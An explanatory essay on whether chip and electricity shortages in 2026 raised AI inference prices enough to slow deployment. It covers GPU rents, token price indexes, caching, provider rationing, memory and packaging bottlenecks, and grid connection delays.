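# Could Rising Inference Prices Slow the Deployment of AI?

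## What would it mean for prices to limit the pace of AI deployment?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output. Every chatbot answer and every step a coding agent takes is inference. It runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designs, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Providers usually charge business customers per million tokens of text going in and out, with a token being about three quarters of a word. Chip rent, the market price of using one GPU for one hour, is the closest thing the AI industry has to a raw-material cost.

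Demand for chips can grow much faster than supply. If ten times as many people use AI, each ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times the computing power, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. The price brake is the hypothesis that a chip shortage will make inference more expensive and so slow the spread of AI. It matters for AI safety because slower deployment would lengthen the oversight window without a law or an agreed pause. The oversight window is the time between a capability becoming available and its wide use, when people can put tests, rules and monitoring in place.

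### The feedback loop

More deployment increases demand for computing, which raises prices and slows further deployment. The governor on a steam engine works the same way. Two weighted balls spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage automatically closes the steam valve partway. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. But a governor only holds the engine near a set speed, and only if every joint in the linkage is tight.

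Rising prices would likewise limit deployment to the pace at which chips arrive, which is fast. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use, judged by imperfect proxies, was growing about tenfold. If those were the growth rates of supply and of demand at a constant price, then after a year prices would have to be high enough that buyers gave up about two thirds of what they would otherwise have bought, yet deployment would still have more than tripled. AI use can therefore grow rapidly even while high prices are limiting it. The tenfold figure is also a poor measure of how much buyers would have wanted from large models, because it counts only tokens that were actually served, many of them probably by small, cheap models.

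The clearest statement of the argument is Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a note in which the trading firm responds to a Substack scenario where AI displaces workers on a vast scale. The note argues that replacing white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing than AI now uses, so rapid automation would push up the cost of each additional unit of computing. Firms would stop replacing workers wherever that cost exceeded the cost of human labour, a limit the note calls "a natural economic boundary". Fortune (2026) attributes the note to Frank Flight. The editorial *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* concludes more broadly that model-makers will pass on their rising costs, users will have to economise, and uptake of AI will slow.

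*Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a blog post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that prices could also rise because AI becomes more valuable. If one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, could run an AI software engineer as capable as a human, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market rate when he wrote. Low-value uses such as mass-produced short videos would become too expensive, but the most valuable work would continue. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion post by the economist Noah Smith, adds that if computing is limited, people could still have work that AI does better, because the chips would be used for more valuable tasks.

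These writers are concerned with jobs, profits and the spread of the technology. None of them argues that a delay would help anyone oversee AI. The full hypothesis therefore needs four links:

1. Scarcity of chips and electricity raises token prices.
2. Higher token prices raise the cost per task, meaning the full cost of getting one piece of work done by AI, with failed attempts and human checking included.
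3. A higher cost per task reduces use.
4. Reduced use lengthens the oversight window, and somebody uses the extra time.

A shortage of computing power can also slow AI deployment without raising prices, if companies ration access instead. The Economist reported that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic throttled access to its tools at busy times, OpenAI shut its video generator to free computing power, and GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for its coding assistant. Such rationing may slow deployment as much as higher prices would, but it wouldn't show up in list prices.

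### How a chip-hour becomes tokens

A provider rents chips by the hour and sells tokens, and the number of tokens it gets from an hour varies greatly because of how models run. A large model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which are stored in memory next to the chip's processing cores. The chip first processes all the input tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. It then produces the output one token at a time, a stage called decode, and fetches the parameters from memory again for each new token. With a single user, the processing cores are idle for most of the decode stage while the parameters are fetched.

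The remedy is batching. The provider handles many users' requests together, so that one pass through the parameters yields a token for each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the simplest case, a model on one chip with short inputs:

chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × B) and 2N ÷ C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch, B the bytes the chip can fetch from memory per second, and C the arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is the time spent fetching parameters, which shrinks as the batch grows. The second is the time spent on arithmetic, which stays the same per token. A bigger batch makes tokens cheaper until the two terms are equal, at b = (p × C) ÷ 2B, and after that it only makes users wait longer.

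For an H100 running at its advertised speeds, with two bytes per parameter, the best batch size is about 300 requests. If the chip rents for $2 an hour and runs Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, a single user would get about 740,000 tokens an hour, at $2.70 per million. Three hundred users sharing the chip would get more than 220 million in total, at about one cent per million. Real services fall well short of this. The fastest one Erdil cites, from 2024, charged 20 cents per million tokens and ran at about 400 tokens per second, roughly twice what a single chip could manage for one user. A version of this calculation that allows for several chips puts the provider's price at less than twice the chip rent.

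Faster answers cost more to provide. To speed up, a provider cuts the batch size and splits the model across more chips. Each chip then has less data to fetch, but the chips lose time exchanging results. In Erdil's full model, Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger Meta model, can reach at most 122 tokens per second for one user, however much the provider spends. The setup that best matches how much customers appear to value speed runs at half that rate and costs $1.31 per million tokens. A provider whose chip rent has risen can therefore hold its price for a while by serving people more slowly. It can slow down only to the minimum speed users find acceptable, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 35 tokens per second.

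The length of the input matters even more. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 recent Nvidia chips, and adjusted the results to match real test runs. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, it estimates that a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens per second, or 20 million per chip-hour. At a rent of $6 per chip-hour, a million output tokens cost 30 cents. That rent is close to the $6.17 that *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026) gives for a comparable chip in August 2026. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session, Epoch AI's estimate of total output falls fortyfold, which raises the cost to about $12 per million at the same rent.

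### From tokens to a finished task

Buyers want work done, and tokens are only the means. An identity connects the two:

cost per task = tokens per task × (chip rent ÷ tokens produced per chip-hour) × markup

The middle term is the chip cost of one token, and multiplying it by the markup gives the price per token. Tokens per task should include those used in failed attempts. The wages of whoever checks the result are added separately, and chip rent doesn't directly affect them. The markup covers the provider's other costs and its profit, and it can fall below one when investors bear a loss. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* argued in March 2026 that AI companies were selling at a loss to win users and would have to raise prices once they went public.

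Because the identity is a product, a rise in one factor can disappear behind a fall in another. In this invented example chip rent doubles and the task becomes cheaper:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip rent per hour | $2 | $4 |
| Tokens per chip-hour | 10 million | 30 million |
| Chip cost per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.13 |
| Markup | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens per task | 2 million | 1.5 million |
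| Cost per task | $0.80 | $0.40 |

Better serving software has tripled the output of each chip, and a better model needs a quarter fewer tokens to finish the job. But the cost per job can also rise while token prices fall, if the AI is given larger jobs. One that takes 10 million tokens costs $2.67 at the new, lower token price. *AI inference costs set to soar* (Davison, 2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that inference costs per agentic workflow, a job that AI carries out in many steps, will rise more than fivefold through 2028 even as model prices fall. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) explains that computing per task often grows faster than the length of the work, because at each step the model has to process a growing history of instructions, intermediate results and retrieved documents.

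### Four different "prices of AI"

Much of the disagreement about whether AI is getting more expensive comes from people measuring different things. The list price is the price per million tokens that a provider publishes for a given model. The effective token price is the average that buyers pay, which reflects discounts, their choice of models, and caching, which lets them pay less for input the provider has already processed. The effective price can fall even if list prices stay the same, because buyers move to cheaper models. A usage-weighted index of effective token prices fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August 2026, according to Flight, while chip rents recovered from their June lows.

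The constant-capability price is the lowest price at which a fixed level of performance is available, and it can move independently of list prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) combines current prices for 318 models with 62 historical prices and finds that the price of equal quality fell 99.3% from early 2023 to late 2025. Over a longer period, the list prices of flagship models showed almost no trend. The contrast arises partly because Du counts a model as a flagship only if its input costs more than $5 per million tokens, so a model that became cheap would leave the category. The finding is still consistent with a market in which the best model stays expensive while the previous year's best becomes cheap.

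Finally, there is the total bill, which is price times quantity. Headlines about rising AI costs are often about this total. Capelouto (2026), in *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn*, describes reports from two consulting firms that question whether companies can sustain their spending. Axios had noted in March that corporate spending was rising while token prices fell. A bill that grows because a firm uses more AI is a sign that deployment is spreading. Cost per task is the quantity to watch for signs that prices are slowing deployment. The list prices of the newest models also matter, since the oversight window opens when a capability is new.

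### How strongly buyers respond

The third link depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price rise cuts use by about 5%, so the total bill rises by about 4.5%. If the elasticity is above one, a price rise cuts use enough to reduce the total bill.

Elasticity also determines whether greater efficiency raises or lowers total computing use. When efficiency raises the total use of a resource, as happened with English coal after steam engines improved, it is called the Jevons effect. Suppose better software halves the computing each task needs, and the cost per task halves with it. At an elasticity of 1.5, people run 2.8 times as many tasks, so total computing rises by 41%. At 0.5, they run 1.4 times as many, and total computing falls by 29%. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress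 likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* notes that efficiency has often raised total water use, while better fuel economy in cars has tended simply to save drivers money.

In the earlier case, where demand grows tenfold in a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, prices need to rise only 1.7-fold to match demand to supply if the elasticity is 2. They need to rise 2.9-fold if it is 1, and more than eightfold if it is 0.5. When buyers respond strongly to price, a smaller increase is enough to slow deployment, but the same buyers will also expand their use quickly when prices fall.

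## Did AI become more expensive in 2026?

Renting chips became much more expensive in 2026, while the average token became cheaper from the spring onwards. At the end of November, Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that people treat both prices as measures of AI demand, although they had moved in opposite directions. The price brake works only if the two prices move roughly together.

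### Chip rents

GPU rental prices started rising in late 2025. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, a one-year contract for an H100 cost as little as $1.70 per chip-hour that October and $2.35 by March 2026. Prices for newer chips rose faster. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Renting a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour in mid-April, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out GPUs, raised its prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three.

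The longer minimum is itself a price increase, because a start-up that needs chips for one year now has to commit to three and loses money if rents fall in the meantime. An index of hourly rents doesn't measure this, or whether chips are available at all. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers who had capacity wouldn't give it up even after prices rose.

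Rents dipped in June, then climbed to $6.17 an hour in August, according to Flight. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the rent of the B200, a widely used Blackwell chip, rose 48% between late August and late November. It peaked at close to $10 an hour on 8 November, more than three times the February price, though this ratio is rough because the two figures come from different sources.

After that, rents fell. The table uses data from Ornn, a firm that bases its index on actual rental deals. The Chinese-language news feed SpaceX资讯 reported the data in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). The peaks are calculated from the percentage falls that Ornn gives. The last column comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and may use a different method. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the B300 is a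 later Blackwell chip.

| Chip | Autumn peak, per hour | About 23 November | 28 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | about $7.80 (11 November) | $6.53 | $6.88 |
| B200 | about $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | $9.52 |
| B300 | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | $10.85 |

SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips on a large scale, also cut its asking price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, about what Anthropic and Google were already paying for large clusters. The cut removed the premium that smaller customers had been paying to get chips. Parekh adds that Anthropic won't renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate, which suggests that it expects rental prices to fall.

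Musk disputes that demand is weakening. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026), he says that Anthropic told him it would very probably keep renting from SpaceX, on a much larger scale, and that Google wants more capacity too. He has an interest in saying so, since Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. But in early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who see some AI start-ups quietly trying to offload capacity they had committed to.

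So far, prices have fallen modestly from a very high level. By 28 November, B200 and H200 prices had recovered part of the drop, and a B200 still cost about 50% more than in August.

### Why the rent figures disagree

In mid-October an H100 rented for either $2.74 or $3.53 an hour, depending on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the lower figure comes from completed rentals at specialised GPU clouds and gives more weight to high-volume deals. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, which lowers the average. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. It counts a tiny provider as much as a big one, and may include rates that no customer has accepted.

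Comparing SemiAnalysis' $2.35 for March with the advertised rate for October gives a rise of 50%, while using the October transaction price gives 17%. Neither comparison is sound, because the March figure is for a one-year contract and both October figures are for shorter rentals.

A contract price reflects what both sides expect rents to be over the whole term, so it usually moves less than the spot price, the price for chips available now. Contracts also delay the effect of a shortage on providers' costs. A company that signed a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 was still paying that rate the following August, regardless of spot rents. When a rent index jumps, the average provider's costs therefore rise by less at first. If rents stay high, those costs keep rising as old contracts expire.

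Averaging over time causes another apparent contradiction. Ornn's B200 index fell 8.8% from its November peak, yet EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives a monthly increase of 10.9% for the same chip. Both figures can be right if rents climbed through October and peaked in early November, because November's average could then be well above October's even though rents were falling for most of the month.

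The size of the price increase depends more on the chip than on any of these factors. The H100 rented for $2.95 in late November, only about a quarter more than the March contract price, while the B200's rental price had more than doubled since April. Headlines about soaring GPU rents mostly describe the newer chips.

### Rationing in the spring

Suppose a provider can serve 100 requests a minute but receives 150 at its list price. If the price elasticity of demand is one, raising the price by 50% would reduce demand to 100. If the provider keeps its list price, it has to refuse or delay a third of the requests. It serves 100 requests a minute in both cases, but a price increase drives away the customers who value the service least, while a usage cap restricts those who use it most.

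The big American providers mostly rationed usage in the spring of 2026, partly because list prices are awkward to raise. Customers build them into their budgets and products, and an increase prompts them to look elsewhere. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate spending company Ramp, who has seen billions of dollars of business spending move between providers when a new model comes out. Subscribers also pay a flat monthly fee and nothing extra for each token, so raising the fee gives those who stay no reason to use less, and providers have to limit their usage instead.

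Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits* describes changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in April. OpenAI began charging users of Codex, its coding app, per token instead of per message, and ended an offer that had doubled their usage limits for months. Anthropic stopped customers from running OpenClaw, an outside agent tool, on their Claude subscriptions and sent them to its API, the developer interface that charges per token. Boris Cherny, an executive on Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API.

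The Economist reported throttling and closed sign-ups, and Tunguz also blames the shortage for outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI. He quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying the company was making "very tough trades" because it lacked computing power.

Some of these measures effectively raised prices without requiring a change in any published price per token. When the offer that doubled the Codex allowance ended, someone who had been using all of it got half as many tokens for the same fee, so each token cost twice as much. OpenClaw users went from a flat fee to a metered one.

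Nobody knows how much use the rationing prevented, because there is no public count of refused requests or abandoned projects. It probably most affected people who ran agents for hours at a time. The most drastic restriction was Anthropic's decision to limit its newest model to roughly forty organisations. This delayed wide use of a new capability far more directly than a price increase would have. But Tunguz cites both security and capacity as reasons, so it isn't clear that a company with plenty of chips would have released the model sooner.

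### List prices

Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, raised its API list prices by 83% in the first months of 2026, and in April it announced a further 8% increase for its latest models. Where both increases applied, the price per token almost doubled. Fast Company Middle East puts Zhipu's gross margin on API sales at 3% in 2024 and 19% in 2025, so the increases may partly have corrected prices that were too low to last.

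Its competitor Alibaba did the opposite and made its Qwen-3.6 model free on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. People used nearly 1.5 trillion tokens in one day.

In the United States, new top models temporarily pushed up the average price. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price Anthropic's customers paid per token spiked when the company launched Fable 5 in March, and that the average price OpenAI's customers paid spiked when it launched Sol in July. Both spikes faded because, according to Kharazian, businesses are willing to pay high prices but compare them with the alternatives, and the mid-tier models are very good.

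By late summer most of the news was of cuts. OpenAI had reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, by 80% since its launch. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper successors to their main models about an hour apart. Heffernan (2026), in *AI Development*, lists the prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $20.00 |
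| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Opus 5.5 was 20% cheaper than Opus 5, and the two OpenAI models cost roughly half as much as their predecessors. If Heffernan's comparison for Luna uses the price after the 80% cut, a Luna token ended up costing about a tenth of what it did when GPT-5.6 Luna came out.

The price gap between models is now much larger than any of these changes. An output token from Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much as one from Luna, so what a business pays depends mostly on which model it picks for each job. List prices per token may also become less important. In September, Friar said she would like to move business customers to paying only for completed work, which would mean publishing prices per finished task.

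### What buyers paid per token

Two public indexes track the effective token price. The data company Silicon Data averages the prices of many models, weighted by the volume of tokens sold. Its index peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and fell 54%, to below $1, in October. Ramp bases its index on what businesses that use its spending software pay OpenAI and Anthropic. That index peaked at $1.22 in late February and had fallen 48%, to about 63 cents, by October. Phillips reports both sets of figures. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from September, gives a slightly different peak of $1.15 in March, possibly because Ramp revises at least some of its data when late transactions come in.

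Both indexes can fall without any price cut, and caching is one reason. In a long coding job, most of what an agent feeds into the model is history that the provider has already processed. With Opus 5.5, cached input costs 20 cents per million tokens instead of $4. Heffernan reports that this was a cut of 60%, so the earlier rate was 50 cents, and the 20% cut in the other rates implies $5 and $25 for Opus 5. Here is an invented agent session of one million tokens at both sets of prices, leaving out any fee for storing the cache:

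| | Tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached input | 950,000 | $0.475 | $0.19 |
| New input | 40,000 | $0.20 | $0.16 |
| Output | 10,000 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | $0.925 | $0.55 |

Without caching, the same session on Opus 5.5 would cost $4.16. Caching is how businesses can pay an average of well under a dollar for models with list prices of several dollars. The table also shows that this session became 41% cheaper, although the main rates fell by only 20%. Anthropic estimates that a typical job became about 40% cheaper.

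Caching also makes the effective price a poor guide to the cost per task. Suppose the agent takes more steps and rereads another million cached tokens. The job now costs 75 cents instead of 55, or 36% more, but the average price per million tokens falls from 55 cents to 37.5. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that the growing use of agents for long sessions is one reason average prices are falling. To the extent that he's right, the indexes overstate how much cheaper it has become to get work done.

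The other reason is that customers switch models. In April 2026, Ramp found that businesses paid an effective $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-tier model. A company that moved all its work from Opus to Sonnet would have paid 38% less per token without any price cut. Switching models can also raise the average. Ramp mentions software tools whose updates change the default to a more expensive model, which customers may not notice until the next invoice.

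Ramp's data allow a rough estimate of how much switching to cheaper models lowered the average price of a token last summer. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts their share of spending in September at 67.7%. If 45% of the tokens account for about 68% of the spending, a frontier token costs roughly two and a half times as much as the average non-frontier token. At that ratio, the move from 53% to 45% lowers the average price by about 7%.

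Yet between 1 August and early September, OpenAI's effective price fell 38%, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents, according to Roytburg. The shift from frontier to cheaper models explains only a small part of these declines. Price cuts, caching and switching between models of the same tier probably account for most of the rest.

Open-weight models are another popular explanation. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, told Phillips that the fall comes partly from customers sending work to open models instead of frontier ones. That can lower Silicon Data's index, but it can't directly lower Ramp's, which excludes open models and fell by almost as much. In September, only 6.4% of the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI used open models. Competition from open models may still have pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to cut their prices.

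Ramp's index largely tracks the price of coding with agents, where caching saves the most. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of those businesses are in technology, finance and technical services. A law firm that asks a top model short, unrelated questions would have little cached input and would pay far more per token.

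Prices kept falling in November. Kharazian reported on 11 November that the average price had dropped another 21% in a month, which would put Ramp's index at around 50 cents. Frontier models' share of spending rose slightly in October, to 69.5%, so there is little sign that buyers switching to cheaper models caused the drop this time. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49% from late August to late November. Over the same three months, the price of renting a B200 rose 48%.

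EconoTimes reports a steeper drop for large models in general, with the volume-weighted average price 39% lower in November than in October. Use of two cheap Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, grew over the same month, so at least part of the drop probably came from a change in which models people bought.

Whether AI became more expensive in 2026 therefore depends on the price being measured. A company renting Blackwell chips by the hour paid about three times as much in November as in February. Heavy users of some subscriptions got fewer tokens for the same money starting in April. Businesses buying tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic paid, on average, less than half as much per token in November as at the peak in late winter. The chip shortage affected users in the spring, mainly through limits on access, but the much larger rise in chip rents that followed did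 not raise the average price of a token.

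## How far can shortages of chips and electricity raise the price?

Chip rents roughly tripled between February and November 2026 because manufacturers couldn't supply chips as fast as AI companies wanted them. How much higher rents can go and how long they can stay there depend on what limits supply.

To run a model, a company needs chips, a building and a power supply, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. In 2024 and 2025 companies most often ran short of power, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank. By the spring of 2026 chips were becoming the tightest limit. C. C. Wei, head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI chips, said the bottleneck was his company's output, "not the power consumption". The two shortages also affect each other. A company that expects to wait for electricity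 orders fewer chips, so chipmakers have less reason to expand, and chips may then be scarce when the electricity arrives.

### Chips, memory and packaging

An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's parameters and the text it is working on. A factory cuts the dies from silicon discs called wafers, and advanced packaging then joins the dies and memory into one unit. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished chips.

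TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest Nvidia and Google chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run at about 100% and sometimes above it, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. Customers have booked its more advanced 2-nanometre lines through 2028 and all the output of an Arizona factory that TSMC hasn't started building. CNAS estimates that a new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that supply wouldn't meet demand until 2027.

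AI companies used to get more logic dies by outbidding smartphone makers for TSMC's production slots. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic production, but more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging. These designers could still take much more logic production from other customers, but doubling their use three times would take almost all of it, and some of TSMC's lines are already full.

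Almost no other buyers of HBM are left to outbid, so in the short run memory makers can produce more only by converting production from DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones and computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DRAM, so a factory that switches a tenth of its wafers loses a tenth of its DRAM and gains HBM equal to only about 3% of its former output. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the global PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

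Agents have added to the demand for memory. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, against 1.4 trillion for humans. Most of what agents read is text they have already seen. To cache that text, the provider has to keep the results of processing it in memory, so caching made memory scarcer in 2026 even as it helped to lower the average token price.

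Kwak Noh-jung, who heads SK Hynix, one of the three main HBM makers, has said the shortage could last until 2030. He has an interest in saying so, since worried customers sign longer contracts at higher prices. But a long shortage is plausible, because memory makers cut spending on new factories in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. Density improvements, which once let them raise output with fewer new factories, have also stalled over the past decade.

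The shortage of chip packaging has eased the most. Packaging was the tightest limit in 2023, and TSMC has greatly expanded its capacity since then. But analysts still cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production this year from four million to three million, reportedly because there wasn't enough packaging capacity. The next shortage may be of ordinary processors (CPUs), which agents use for tasks such as browsing the web.

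### What electricity adds to the price of a token

A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) explains that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling. Each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, therefore needs roughly 2 kilowatts. American industrial customers paid about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour on average in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At that price, the electricity for each chip costs about 16 cents an hour, while a recent Nvidia chip rented for $6.17 an hour in August.

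The last column of the table uses the earlier estimate that such a chip produces 20 million output tokens an hour when it runs Kimi K2.6 with short inputs. The top price, 20 cents, is the upper end of the average US price's range since 2000, adjusted for inflation.

| Power price per kWh | Electricity per chip-hour | As a share of a $6.17 rent | Electricity per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
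| 8 cents | 16 cents | 2.6% | 0.8 cents |
| 16 cents | 32 cents | 5.2% | 1.6 cents |
| 20 cents | 40 cents | 6.5% | 2.0 cents |

Doubling the price of electricity from 8 to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour would add less than a cent to the cost of a million tokens, compared with about 31 cents for chip rent. At late November's B200 rent of $9.52 an hour, electricity at 8 cents would be only 1.7% of the rent.

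Electricity is a larger share of the rent for companies that rent chips cheaply on long contracts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated that renting computing capacity costs $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt per year. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 million at 8 cents each. Electricity is therefore 5% to 7% of the rent. At that share, doubling the price of power still wouldn't change what most users do.

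Even sharp increases in regional power prices add little to the cost of a chip-hour by the same arithmetic. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. If an operator's entire power price rose by 76% from 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip-hour would cost 12 cents more, or 2% of the August rent. Such an increase would affect households far more than AI companies.

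### Waiting for a connection

A chip that rents for $6.17 an hour and draws 2 kilowatts earns about $3 for every kilowatt-hour it uses, nearly 40 times what the electricity costs. An operator with chips in a warehouse waiting for power would therefore pay several times the normal electricity price to switch them on a few months earlier. Electricity limits AI mainly by limiting how many chips can run, and a shortage can raise chip rents much more than higher power bills would.

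The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, from April 2025, projected that data centres' electricity use would more than double, from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. Our World in Data notes that projections vary between sources far more than estimates of past use do. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, projected that data centres' share of the country's electricity use would rise from 4.4% in 2023 to between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

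Connecting a data centre to the grid can take much longer than building it. An AI data centre with a capacity of a gigawatt takes only about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, warned in 2024 that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. A new data centre usually needs a substation and sometimes new transmission lines and power plants, and the equipment for these can take years to arrive. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that buyers of large power transformers waited 128 weeks on average in the second quarter of 2025. At the end of that year, orders for gas turbines at GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, stretched into 2029.

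PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year. In the December 2025 auction, for the year starting in June 2027, it reached the cap of $333.44. For a chip that needs 2 kilowatts, even the capped price comes to 67 cents a day, or less than 3 cents an hour. More importantly, PJM bought about 6,600 megawatts less than its reliability target, even at more than eleven times the 2024–25 price.

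Companies that can't get a grid connection in time generate their own power, typically from natural gas. This shortens the wait from years to months for those that can get turbines. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. But turbines can also pollute the air nearby. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory diseases, spiked in parts of Memphis near xAI's Colossus 1 data centre after the company installed turbines there.

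Another option is to use the existing grid better. Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could free up 76 gigawatts of capacity if data centres partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual electricity use by 0.25%, or about 22 hours of full operation. He adds that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

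In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts. Those that agree to cut their consumption when the grid is strained would get faster treatment. In December the commission ordered the grid operator PJM to write clear rules for data centres that locate next to power plants. New rules can shorten the queue for a connection, but data centres would still wait as long for transformers.

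Some communities oppose data centres altogether. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of US projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, and by early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, had proposed statewide pauses. Developers can often build elsewhere, so a local ban usually just delays them. Simultaneous bans in many of the places that still have spare grid capacity would be much harder to get around.

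### Capacity keeps growing during the shortage

Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100s. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that it may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers.

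These figures describe new chips, but the total stock matters more for inference because old chips keep working. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

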